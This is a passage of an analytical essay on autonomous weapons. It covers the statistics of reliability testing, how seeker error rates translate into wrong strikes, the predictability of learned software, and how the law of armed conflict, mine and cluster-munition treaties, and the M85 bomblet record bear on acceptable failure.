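Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires about ten times as many trials. These trial counts are minimums because they assume no failures. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials to demonstrate 99% reliability.

The same test result can support different reliability figures, depending on the confidence level. A technical report from JPL, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses the example of five trials without a failure. By the formula, five successes support a reliability of 87% at 50% confidence, or 55% at 95% confidence. A manufacturer who quotes the 87% without the confidence level is not lying, but makes five trials sound like much better evidence than they are. The 14 bombs dropped on Iran, taken alone, support a reliability of only 81% at 95% confidence.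 The evidence for the bomb's reliability comes mostly from earlier tests and well-understood physics.

Nobody can run the roughly three million failure-free tests needed to show that a fuze's safety failure rate is below one in a million. The Navy's Mark series of safety and arming devices had the best record Fowler could point to, with more than 175,000 in service and no safety failure, but that record shows only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 17 in a million. Designers get to one in a million by requiring two safety features, each with a failure rate of no more than one in a thousand, and multiplying the rates. Roughly 3,000 trials of each feature can support the one-in-a-thousand rate.

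The multiplication is valid only if the features fail independently. Fowler describes a device that requires two launch signals, both direct-current voltages. A single stray 28-volt current could imitate both. Engineers call this a common mode failure, and it would make failure far more likely than the supposed one in a million.

This method is harder to apply to target selection. A designer could require a camera and a radar to agree before the weapon strikes, which should remove some errors. But a civilian truck that looks like a rocket launcher to a camera may also have about the same size and shape on radar, so the designer can't simply multiply the two error rates to get the combined rate. Developers of self-driving cars also have trouble proving reliability. In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles,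 and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, and concluded that test-driving alone could not supply the evidence.

### The same seeker on two roads

A commander can't predict how many strikes will be wrong from a weapon's error rates alone, even if testers know those rates precisely. Suppose a munition's seeker flags 95% of military trucks and 2% of civilian trucks as targets. It encounters 10 military and 490 civilian trucks on one road, and 10 of each on another. On average, it would flag about ten civilian trucks on the first road and fewer than one on the second.

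| | 10 military, 490 civilian | 10 military, 10 civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Wrong flags | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 49% | 98% |
| Recall (share of military trucks flagged) | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy (share of all trucks classified correctly) | 97.9% | 96.5% |

The weapon is the same on both roads, but on the first, slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. A munition with a single warhead that dives on its first match is therefore more likely to hit a civilian truck there than a military one. With these error rates, wrong flags are as common as correct ones when there are 47.5 civilian trucks for each military one.

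Accuracy is higher on the road where the weapon is more dangerous because the seeker classifies most of the 490 civilian trucks correctly, and these easy cases far outnumber the rest. A seeker that never flagged anything would score 98% on that road, slightly better than the real one. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which is 99.99999% accurate but useless. Accuracy also changes with the mix of trucks in the test set. A panel member at the UN webinar that Richard summarised said that manufacturers' figures are not always independently confirmed.

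Engineers can make the seeker stricter, so that the army makes fewer wrong engagements but misses more targets. Suppose that with a higher threshold it flags only 70% of military trucks and 0.2% of civilian ones. On the crowded road, it would then produce seven correct flags and about one wrong flag. Common summary scores such as F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, obscure this tradeoff because they give both equal weight. The Department of Defense wants testers to check that developers have weighted the two as the weapon's users would. The department doesn't mention people who might be in the civilian trucks, whom the law of armed conflict protects regardless of the users' preferences.

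To bring wrong flags down to 1% of all flags on the crowded road while still finding 95% of the military trucks, the seeker would need a false-flag rate of about 0.02%, a hundredth of the original 2%. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence, testers would need to show the seeker about 15,300 civilian trucks without one wrong flag. The mix of trucks in the test would also have to resemble the mix on the road. If the test fleet lacks the one model of tanker that the seeker confuses with a launcher, the result will not predict the false-flag rate on a road full of those tankers.

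### Why learned software strains the definition

Software doesn't wear out, but if it misreads a certain image once, it will generally misread that image every time, and so will every munition with the same version. A hundred munitions may therefore make the same mistake on the same morning, a possibility that the formula for random failures leaves out. The Department of Defense's safety standard accepts that engineers cannot estimate software's reliability as they do hardware's, so it prescribes how much analysis and testing the software needs, based on how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has. In the highest category of control, "autonomous", the software controls hazardous equipment and nobody can reliably detect a fault and intervene in time. If a mishap with such software could kill someone, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code,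 and carry out in-depth safety testing.

This substitute works less well for software that learns from examples. An engineer can read a rule that makes a missile ignore anything slower than 250 metres per second. But a vision model's behaviour comes from perhaps hundreds of millions of numerical parameters, and an engineer can learn little from the surrounding code about which trucks the model will confuse. According to slides from a 2023 conference of the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, the standard then contained no guidance on machine learning and the Pentagon was revising it.

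Testers of ordinary weapons also get much of their evidence from theory. If a bomb lands where it should when dropped from 5,000 and 7,000 metres, physics gives them good reason to expect that it will from 6,000. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page by its test office, explains that testers have no comparable theory for predicting how learned systems will perform between tested conditions, because a small change in the input can change the output chaotically. These systems' errors also include more extreme outliers than classical statistics assumes, especially on inputs far from the training data. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Even 30,000 trials would cover only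 0.003% of a billion situations.

That small percentage doesn't by itself prevent a good estimate. A pollster can estimate how a country will vote from a random sample of a thousand people, and a tester could estimate a seeker's average error rate in the same way. But testers can't draw a random sample of the situations a future war will produce, because nobody has a list of them. An average can also hide one village where the seeker is wrong about nearly everything, and two weapons with the same average may differ greatly in how well a user can anticipate such places.

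#### New surroundings

Learned models often lose accuracy quickly when the surroundings differ from their training data, even in ways that a person would consider irrelevant. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In a less obvious example from the same paper, engineers might train a weapon on many landscapes but field-test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it after each round. The adjustments gradually fit the weapon to Europe and make it perform worse in the tropics, where nobody is testing it.

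Developers normally set aside part of their data for a final test, so that the model can't succeed by memorising its training examples. But if all the pictures come from the same forest, the test doesn't show how the model would perform in a desert. Developers can cheaply add artificial pictures of deserts. However, as the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI points out, neither developers nor operators usually know beforehand which patterns in the data the model will rely on, so they can't be sure that the artificial pictures reproduce those patterns.

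#### An enemy who reacts, and users who improvise

Unlike sand, an enemy studies a weapon and has every reason to make the conditions of use differ from those of the test. Suppose a seeker misses 5% of military trucks in tests, mostly those with a certain kind of load cover. Once the enemy notices, it will put that cover on every truck, and the miss rate in battle will be much higher than 5%. The enemy could also park trucks among civilian traffic. The seeker's error rates would stay the same, but it would wrongly flag many more civilian vehicles, as on the crowded road. Adversarial testing, in which a team tries to fool the system before the enemy does, helps against the tricks that the team thinks of.

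A weapon's users also change the conditions. According to the Department of Defense, engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The crews could see whether the new technique worked and adjust. An autonomous weapon sent on a new kind of mission has nobody aboard to notice that it cannot handle the mission, so testers would have to find that out beforehand.

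#### Updates

Test results apply only to the version tested. If a manufacturer retrains its drone's software every month, demonstrating 99.9% reliability for each new version would take about 100 trials a day, all successful. Most of these would have to be simulations, and someone would first have to show that the simulator resembles the battlefield in the respects that affect the model's behavior.

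Software that keeps learning after fielding would be even harder to test, because a test shows only how it behaved at the time. The Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, a change its users might barely notice until they send it across a ploughed field. Such a system may also lose its training for rare situations because it meets only common ones, and for a weapon the rare situation might be encountering an ambulance. The guidebook says this kind of learning is not yet widespread but has advantages against an enemy who changes tactics quickly.

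### The test evidence so far

In their 2025 guidebook on AI, the Pentagon's test officials describe traditional comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components. They recommend involving testers from the start of development, continuing tests after fielding, and adding runtime assurance, in which simpler software monitors the learned component and takes over if that component exceeds set limits. The monitor is easier to verify than the learned component and can enforce a boundary or a speed limit well, but it can't recognise a civilian truck unless it has its own way to distinguish civilian trucks from military ones.

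Some members of the UN panel were stricter. They argued that an AI system is unsuitable for a task if it can't meet the thresholds in existing military safety standards, and that nobody should lower those thresholds or substitute a general benchmark. The guidebook on autonomous systems notes that outdated or excessive testing delays equipment that soldiers need. That is a good reason to replace slow methods with faster ones that provide equally strong evidence, but not to accept weaker evidence. An army needs less evidence for a weapon that will operate in a narrower range of conditions. For example, a weapon that can attack only warships in a stretch of open sea doesn't need to be tested in a desert.

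It is doubtful that testers can keep up. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has provided procedures specific to the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems since December 2024. DOT&E, the office in charge of such testing, wrote in its *2025 Annual Report* that its ranges, procedures and workforce must keep pace with autonomy and AI, among other technologies. In June 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the drive to field weapons faster risked outpacing DOT&E, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E had received $10.6 million in the 2024 budget year specifically to extend its oversight of weapons on a fast-track purchasing route.

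These findings concern the capacity to test weapons and don't show that any particular weapon fails too often. Outsiders can seldom check how often a weapon fails. Citing security, the Pentagon has removed the public links to its operational test office's annual reports and oversight lists, as the watchdog group POGO found when it republished the documents.

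## How does predictability differ from reliability and from legal foreseeability?

Two munitions can have the same average reliability but differ in predictability, the degree to which a person can say in advance what a system will do in given circumstances. Suppose each makes a wrong engagement 2% of the time, but one errs only in snow and the other errs with no pattern that anyone has found. A commander can avoid the first munition's errors by not launching it in snow, but has no such option with the second.

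If 5% of engagements take place in snow, and the snow-blind munition errs in 40% of those and in no others, its average error rate is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. A commander who knows about the problem with snow can ground the munition when it snows, giving up one engagement in 20 and preventing every error. A commander who doesn't know, and who fights a winter campaign in constant snow, will see 40% of engagements go wrong. The munition is 60% reliable in snow for both commanders, but it is predictable only to the one who knows that snow causes its errors.

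Predictability doesn't stop a weapon from causing awful outcomes, but it can help a commander avoid them. A weapon that struck every ambulance it detected would be perfectly predictable, and a commander who knew this could refuse to launch it. Remarks published as *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) include a contrary view, that focusing on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes.

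### Technical predictability, operational predictability and understandability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two kinds of predictability. A system is technically predictable to the degree that it performs in use as it did in testing. It is operationally predictable to the degree that people can anticipate its individual actions on a mission. Understandability, a separate property, is the degree to which a person can grasp how and why the system behaves as it does.

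One of his examples is a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may be very reliable and technically predictable, but its operators can't know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. The philosopher Nathan Wood replies in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and even of a simple computer program that gives one fixed output for each input. He thinks the useful question is whether people can predict what the system will do given a particular input.

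Wood is right about the machine, but a commander also has to estimate which situations it will encounter. The chance of a wrong engagement is the chance of each situation times the chance of an error in it, summed over all situations. For the snow-blind munition, this is the chance of snow times 0.40. Engineers can supply the error rate and weather forecasters the chance of snow, but nobody has a comparable forecast for the tunnels.

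Someone can also understand a system without being able to predict it, or the reverse. Physicists understand a roulette wheel very well but can't say which number will come up next, while people used willow bark against pain for centuries without knowing why it worked. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, add that neither understandability nor predictability is fixed or universally measurable, because both depend on the user's capacity to understand the system and on the surroundings.

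### Where the surprises come from

*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) uses a standard AI textbook's checklist of what makes an environment harder for a system to handle: the sensors reveal only part of it, the same action can have different results, many other people and machines are acting there, and things change while the system is still computing. By these measures, open sea and sky are fairly easy and cities are hard. Self-driving cars can at least rely on road markings and right-of-way rules, but a weapon in an enemy-held city may not be able to.

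Even with those aids, self-driving cars crashed in ways their designers had not anticipated. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, sorted the crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 by cause. In 50%, the car had probably braked for an obstacle that did not exist, and another vehicle hit it from behind. Unexpected actions by others accounted for 33%, missed detections for 10% and planning mistakes for 7%. Designers had anticipated only the last two, or about one crash in six. The 50% may be too high, because Cummings infers false detections from rear-end collisions, which also make up around 30% of human drivers' crashes. Still, unexpected actions alone accounted for more crashes than the two causes designers had anticipated. In one crash involving an unexpected action, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the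 path of a self-driving car. The car hit her, failed to detect that she was underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

An enemy may unintentionally cause an autonomous weapon to attack the wrong target. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of a fighter whose disguise, meant to stop the weapon from classifying him as a target, leads it to misclassify a civilian. An enemy can also exploit a weapon that always reacts in the same way. Designers can add some randomness to its behaviour, but that makes the weapon harder for its own user to predict too.

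Two systems that each work exactly as specified can interact in ways that testing either one alone would not reveal. Suppose an enemy radar switches off whenever it detects an approaching munition and on again when the munition turns away, while the munition breaks off its dive whenever the signal stops. The two could repeat this cycle for an hour as the wind carries the munition towards a town with a similar radar at its airport. Spazian and colleagues warn that such feedback loops can also arise between the parts of a single weapon, and that machine learning may make them more likely.

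Munitions with the same software behave alike only while that software stays unchanged. If they keep learning in the field, each one learns from different events and their behavior soon diverges, so a crew's experience with one becomes less useful for predicting what another will do. In IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, remarks from 2016, the ethicist Wendell Wallach called it "foolhardy" to deploy systems that can alter their own programming. Wood is much less worried about opaque software, but he leaves such systems out of his argument because they can be unpredictable in a deeper way. He cites a paper on legal reviews by Tim McFarland and Zena Assaad. By Wood's account, they think learning in the field calls for a much stricter review, but they don't argue that it makes a weapon inherently unpredictable or illegal.

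**Swarms.** The rule by which drones in a swarm coordinate can matter more than the quality of each drone. Suppose each of 50 drones has a 2% chance of mistaking a certain bus for a launcher, independently of the others. If the whole swarm attacks whenever one drone reports a target, the chance that it attacks the bus is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If most of the drones have to agree, the chance is practically zero. But drones that run the same software make the same mistakes, so a majority of the 50 may be little more reliable than a single drone. Someone who knows only the 2% figure therefore can't predict how likely the swarm is to attack the bus.

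### A known rate and an unknown next strike

Suppose testers have measured the erratic munition's 2% error rate precisely and none of these complications applies. A commander who launches 100 of these munitions should expect two wrong engagements and has an 87% chance of at least one, but does not know whether the next launch will result in one.

Armies have long used weapons of this kind. Gunners can't say where the next shell will land, but they know from firing tables how widely shells scatter around the aimpoint. If nearly all shells land within 100 metres of the target and a school is 300 metres away, the gunners can fire. A seeker can match the wrong object anywhere in the area that the munition searches, so knowing its error rate does not help the commander keep the errors away from the school.

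An average also leaves out how the errors cluster. If an army launches 100 erratic munitions a day for 50 days and the errors are independent, it will see about two wrong engagements on a typical day and more than five on roughly one day in 65. If the errors have a shared cause, the army might instead see none for 49 days and 100 on the remaining day. The error rate averages 2% in both cases, so a commander who knows only the average can't tell which pattern to expect.

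### What a person should have foreseen

Foreseeability is the legal question of what a person in a given position could and should have anticipated. It matters in the law of armed conflict because many of the rules depend on expected outcomes. Additional Protocol I, for example, prohibits attacks that "may be expected to cause" excessive civilian harm. Kwik and Van Engers explain that the law of armed conflict does not penalise people for accidents, bad luck or reasonable but mistaken expectations if they acted rationally and in good faith. It does require them to take account of what they ought to know, including the available intelligence, the characteristics of the weapon and the conditions that affect its accuracy.

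If the snow-blind munition hits a bus in a snowstorm, the harm was foreseeable to the engineer who recorded its failures in testing. It was also foreseeable to a commander who didn't read the warning in the manual, because a commander should read the manual. It probably wasn't foreseeable to a soldier whose copy had no such warning, unless something, such as an earlier failure in snow, gave the soldier a reason to ask. Legal foreseeability depends on each person's knowledge, training and duty to enquire, even though the machine and its error rate are the same in every case.

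A person can also foresee harm without being able to predict how it will happen. Kwik and Van Engers imagine a gust of wind that carries a missile into a block of flats instead of the military radio station next door. Under most legal systems, they write, the person who launched it has still caused the harm if a reasonable person could have foreseen it. Nobody could have predicted the gust, but anyone who launches missiles should know that wind can blow them off course.

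The House of Lords reasoned similarly in Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), a Scottish negligence case. Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, the vapour exploded, and an eight-year-old boy suffered severe burns. The judges accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but held the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a child playing with the lamps might get burned. Negligence law doesn't govern attacks in war, but the case shows that whether a harm counts as foreseeable can depend on how generally judges describe it.

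A puzzle about autonomous weapons depends on the same choice of description. When UNIDIR released a later study by Holland Michel in 2021, he described the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Spazian and colleagues call this the "known unknowns" paradox. It may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical failure they could not specifically anticipate, but they know that all autonomous systems fail, and that may be reason enough to anticipate harm.

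Deciding how specifically the harm must be described resolves much of the paradox. A workable description would be that this type of weapon, used over this type of place, has an appreciable chance of striking civilians. This is more specific than "this weapon will sometimes fail", which is true of every weapon, but it doesn't require anyone to foresee that a particular seeker will mistake the 10:14 bus for a launcher. On that description, harm from launching 100 erratic munitions over a busy town is foreseeable even though each error is unpredictable. This does not settle whether the commander may lawfully take the risk, although the ICRC regards weapons with unpredictable effects as unlawful by nature.

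What remains of the paradox is the case where nobody has a good estimate of the chance.

### Launching in ignorance

If people are responsible only for what they could foresee, they may prefer not to learn what a system might do. Kwik and Van Engers worry that very opaque software would shield its users and designers from responsibility. They discuss the American case of Michael Coscia, a trader whose software placed false orders to manipulate the market. The court that upheld his conviction relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program that did this. If he had only told a learning program to maximise profit, and it had discovered the tactic by itself, a conviction would have been much less certain.

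Ignorance does not always excuse the user, because foreseeability covers what a person should have known as well as what they did know. A user who could have learned about the snow problem by asking the manufacturer has a weak excuse. The excuse is much stronger if competent testers looked hard for such a weakness and found nothing.

A harder case is a munition that nobody has tested in snow. If its user knows this and launches it in a snowstorm anyway, nobody can say how likely an error is, but the user knows that the estimate is missing. It seems fair to count this against the user, much as one would blame a driver who set off at night without checking the headlights. Not knowing the risk can be a reason not to launch, so it is odd to offer it afterwards as an excuse. Whether launching with this awareness amounts to the knowledge or recklessness that a crime requires is a separate question.

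Spazian and colleagues point out that if the law requires users to understand and anticipate complex systems, those users may carry a heavier burden than users of conventional weapons. Putting all of that burden on the operator would be unfair. In the Patriot incidents of 2003, the army knew about the misclassified tracks but had not told the crews, so the danger was much more foreseeable to the army than to them. *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) proposes treating fault as a failure to educate, which suits this case well.

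### Is good testing enough without an explanation?

Explainability means being able to understand why a system produced a specific output. The panel that Richard summarised in May 2026 called it an unsolved problem for neural networks and other complex models. So it matters whether an army may use a weapon that has done well in tests if nobody can explain its individual decisions.

Wood argues that users need to know when a weapon works and when it doesn't, but usually don't need to know why. He compares opaque weapons to combat dogs. A handler can't read a dog's mind but has learned from long training together when it will behave, and will often predict it better than an animal psychologist could. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, but that a written guide to them wouldn't help a stranger much.

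He also thinks that explanations can do harm. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image classifier produced a heat map of the parts of a photograph that supported the label "Siberian husky", and a nearly identical map for the label "transverse flute". A picture like that might reassure an operator with seconds to decide, and a fuller explanation would take too long to read. An army might also treat having explanations as enough to meet a requirement, and cut back on training. If a weapon operates without supervision after launch, nobody is there to read its explanations.

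Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, makes the opposing case in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). The law of armed conflict requires commanders to use their own judgement. They must decide honestly, on the facts available, whether a civilian has joined the fighting, and must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. A commander who sees only the system's conclusion, and not the facts behind it or how the system weighed them, cannot make these judgements. Good test results don't solve this, because the commander must judge the present attack. The NGO Article 36 makes the more practical objection that users who don't understand a system well enough can no longer predict what it will do.

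An explainable seeker may also be less accurate than an opaque one. Suppose the opaque seeker errs in 1% of engagements and the explainable one in 3%. Choosing the explainable seeker would then mean 20 more wrong engagements in every 1,000, and it would be hard to justify the resulting deaths on grounds of transparency. This is probably the best argument for relying on performance. But the 1% figure holds only in conditions like those of the test, and an explanation can show when conditions have changed in a way that matters. The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable either, since Richard's panel heard that small, purpose-built models can outperform larger ones at specialised tasks.

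The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Wood accepts that explanations are valuable to the engineers who design weapons and investigate their failures. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using a fully opaque weapon could violate the law, but they don't expect commanders to audit software in the field. They want engineers to do that earlier and give commanders clear instructions on when not to use the weapon. Sullivan's argument is strongest for systems that recommend targets to a person, who can still ask for reasons, whereas a commander using an autonomous weapon has to make the judgement before launch.

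Wood's comparison with dogs is also weaker for munitions than for machines that come back. A handler works with one dog for years and usually stays near it, whereas a loitering munition flies out of sight and never returns. Its user can get to know only the model, and a software update may suddenly change how that model behaves. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood 2026) adds that a system can strike reliably without taking account of nearby civilians, so familiarity with how well it hits isn't enough.

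Explanations might also help engineers make the erratic munition's failures more predictable, like those of the snow-blind one. Its errors may follow a pattern that nobody has found yet. If engineers could see which features of an image caused the seeker's errors, they might discover that most involve reflections on wet roads, and commanders could then avoid launching the munition after rain.

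## How much failure and uncertainty does the law of armed conflict allow?

A commander who launches the erratic munition knows that about one engagement in 50 will go wrong. The general rules of the law of armed conflict set no maximum error rate. They use terms such as "excessive" and "feasible", which people have to apply to each attack. Error rates still matter a great deal, but the same rate can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another.

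### Rules that depend on performance

Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC describes these as weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires, in the normal or expected circumstances of use. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and whether an attack is indiscriminate depends on its particular circumstances. An army can therefore commit an indiscriminate attack with a weapon that is not indiscriminate by nature if it uses the weapon in the wrong place.

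The seeker that flags 2% of civilian trucks would be hard to call indiscriminate by nature, because 98% of its flags were correct on the road with ten military and ten civilian trucks. On the road with 490 civilian trucks, slightly more than half of its flags were wrong. In one of its examples, the ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle when the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. This example fits the road with 490 civilian trucks, but it is less clear whether it fits the road with ten. There, the chance that the seeker flags at least one civilian truck is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and the ICRC doesn't say how likely a wrong strike must be before a user should expect it.

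Article 51 also prohibits disproportionate attacks, in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attackers anticipate. Suppose a commander launches ten munitions, each with a 2% chance of hitting a bus and killing the 20 people aboard. The average number of deaths is 10 × 0.02 × 20, or four, but there is an 82% chance that nobody dies and an 18% chance that at least 20 people do. The treaty doesn't specify which of these figures is the "expected" harm. Counting only the most likely outcome would let commanders ignore every risk below 50%, so the average seems a better starting point, though it doesn't show how many people could die.

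The military advantage is also hard to determine in advance. The ICRC accepts that a commander may weigh several strikes together if they belong to one finite attack, as when loitering munitions search for and strike radars during an assault on an air-defence system. Otherwise, the commander must weigh each strike separately. A commander therefore can't justify a likely strike on a bus in one valley by citing the tanks that the same model of munition will destroy elsewhere.

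Under Article 57, attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Whether a weapon may be used therefore depends partly on the alternatives available. A commander with two equally effective munitions, one that errs in 2% of engagements and one that errs in 0.5%, will normally have to use the second, even if the first would have been acceptable on its own. In the ICRC's view, the rule may also require choosing a weapon that lets a person intervene, or that allows time to warn civilians, over an autonomous weapon that is too fast for either. The permitted error rate can thus fall as weapons improve, without any change to the treaty.

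#### A perfect seeker can still strike unlawfully

Tanks and warships are military objectives by nature. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to drive soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while the army uses it this way. If a munition correctly identifies the vehicle and strikes it after the army has returned it to its owner, the strike hits a civilian object. Engineers would probably still record the strike as a success, because the vehicle matched the target profile.

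A person's legal status can change faster than a vehicle's. A soldier may surrender or lose consciousness within seconds, and a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. For these reasons, the ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people and limits other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. These rules would prevent much of the legal error that better sensors cannot prevent.

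Vestner (2025), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization*, argues that AI is likely to make some of the vaguer elements of distinction, proportionality and precautions more objective. Something like this already happens when an engineer sets how confident a seeker must be to declare a match. Under Additional Protocol I, an object normally used for civilian purposes is presumed civilian in case of doubt. An engineer who sets the threshold at 90% has given that doubt a numerical limit, though no state has agreed to it.

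### The mine treaty's percentages

States have occasionally written failure rates into treaties on particular weapons. The clearest case is the CCW's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. It requires every anti-personnel mine scattered by artillery or aircraft to have a mechanism that destroys it and a back-up that deactivates it, for example when a battery runs out. States must design and build these mines so that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand still functions as a mine after 120 days.

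Of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days and up to ten could still work after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in at most 1% of mines, since 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. Testers could show with 95% confidence that the 10% limit is met by testing 29 mines without a failure, and that the 1% limit is met by testing 299 without a failure. The protocol sets no confidence level or test method, so two states could both claim to comply based on very different evidence.

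These percentages limit how long mines stay dangerous but not whom they kill, so a mine that kills a farmer on the tenth day breaks neither limit. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines laid by hand, unless soldiers keep civilians out by fencing, marking and guarding the area, and clear it before they leave. The protocol sets no percentages for scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires an "effective" mechanism to limit how long they stay dangerous, but only "to the extent feasible".

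Most states soon decided that this wasn't enough for anti-personnel mines and, as the ICRC recounts, banned them altogether in a separate treaty in 1997.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons based on their design features, not a low failure rate. A cluster munition is a shell, bomb or rocket that releases many small bombs, called submunitions. According to the ICRC's summary, an exempt weapon can carry at most nine explosive submunitions. Each must detect and attack only one object, and must have electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. An inspector can check the number of submunitions without a test range. The cap also limits the damage if estimates of the failure rate are wrong, because a weapon with nine submunitions can leave at most nine duds.

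One of these features is a form of autonomy. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions, which find a target after release, as autonomous weapons, and some of them fit the exemption. The drafters evidently thought that nine submunitions that detect and target vehicles were less dangerous to civilians than hundreds falling at random.

### A 1% bomblet in Lebanon

Before the convention's final negotiations, some governments wanted to exempt bomblets that had a self-destruct mechanism or a failure rate below some threshold, such as 1%. Their best example was the Israeli M85. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared the bomblet's reputation with what deminers found on the ground. King was a former British bomb-disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines.

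British forces fired 102,802 of these bomblets in Iraq in 2003, in shells that carried 49 each. Their commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%, which would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there recalled two to four duds per shell, or 4% to 8%, which would mean at least 4,000. His figure was an impression, but Israel's use of the M85 in Lebanon in 2006 allowed a proper count. At three sites where the evidence was good enough, King and colleagues found failure rates of at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. Norwegian and British tests had already produced rates above 1%, but far below 10%.

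The sample is small, and it is somewhat skewed because deminers heard only about places where people had found duds. But the skew can't explain the gap. With a failure rate of 1%, about 39% of shells would leave at least one dud. If the researchers had seen only those shells, each fired at a different place, they would have measured a rate of about 2.6%. They also left out shells that had failed to open properly, including three at one site that accounted for 43 duds, so their figures understate the danger to villagers. Norway's foreign ministry funded the study, and Norwegian People's Aid opposes cluster munitions, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

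Several differences between testing and war help explain the result. Testers fired onto hard ground, where the impact fuze usually works and the self-destruct mechanism is rarely needed. The shell's spin, which varies with the firing charge, arms the bomblets, and faster spin produced more duds. Collisions or fragments damaged some bomblets in the air before they had armed, so neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct mechanism could work. Because the two mechanisms shared a cause of failure, multiplying their failure rates could understate how often both would fail. Yet conditions in Lebanon were favourable, with professional gun crews who were not under fire, good weather and mostly hard ground.

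People also disagreed about what counted as a failure. Some sources put the M85's "hazardous dud rate" at 0.06%, which excluded unarmed duds because they were considered harmless. King and colleagues reject the distinction because sensitivity tests showed that rough handling could arm and detonate them.

Even a true failure rate of 1% would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, where the UN's mine-action centre put the total at around four million bomblets of all types. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which reissued the study after Lithuania left the convention, makes the same point with missiles. If 10% of warheads fail, 500 single-warhead missiles leave 50 duds, but 500 missiles with 950 bomblets each leave 47,500.

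A treaty that allowed autonomous weapons a wrong-engagement rate of 1% would run into all these difficulties. Manufacturers would measure the rate in tests, argue over which engagements were wrong, and sell the weapon by the thousand. The rate would also change with the number of civilian vehicles on the road, a problem that bomblets don't have. Design features aren't automatically better, since the M85 had the feature that some governments thought sufficient. The cap of nine submunitions is more useful because it holds however badly the submunitions perform, and a cap on engagements would work similarly for an autonomous weapon.

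### Rockets on Zagreb

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court, twice had to decide what the scatter of artillery fire proved. The first case concerned Milan Martić, president of a self-declared Serb republic in Croatia, who ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb on 2 and 3 May 1995. According to the ICTY's *Summary of Judgement for Milan Martić* (2007), the attacks killed seven people and injured at least 214. Martić's forces used the M-87 Orkan, which launches unguided rockets, each carrying 288 bomblets with 420 steel pellets apiece. They fired from close to the rocket's maximum range of 50 kilometres, at which it could miss by a kilometre in any direction.

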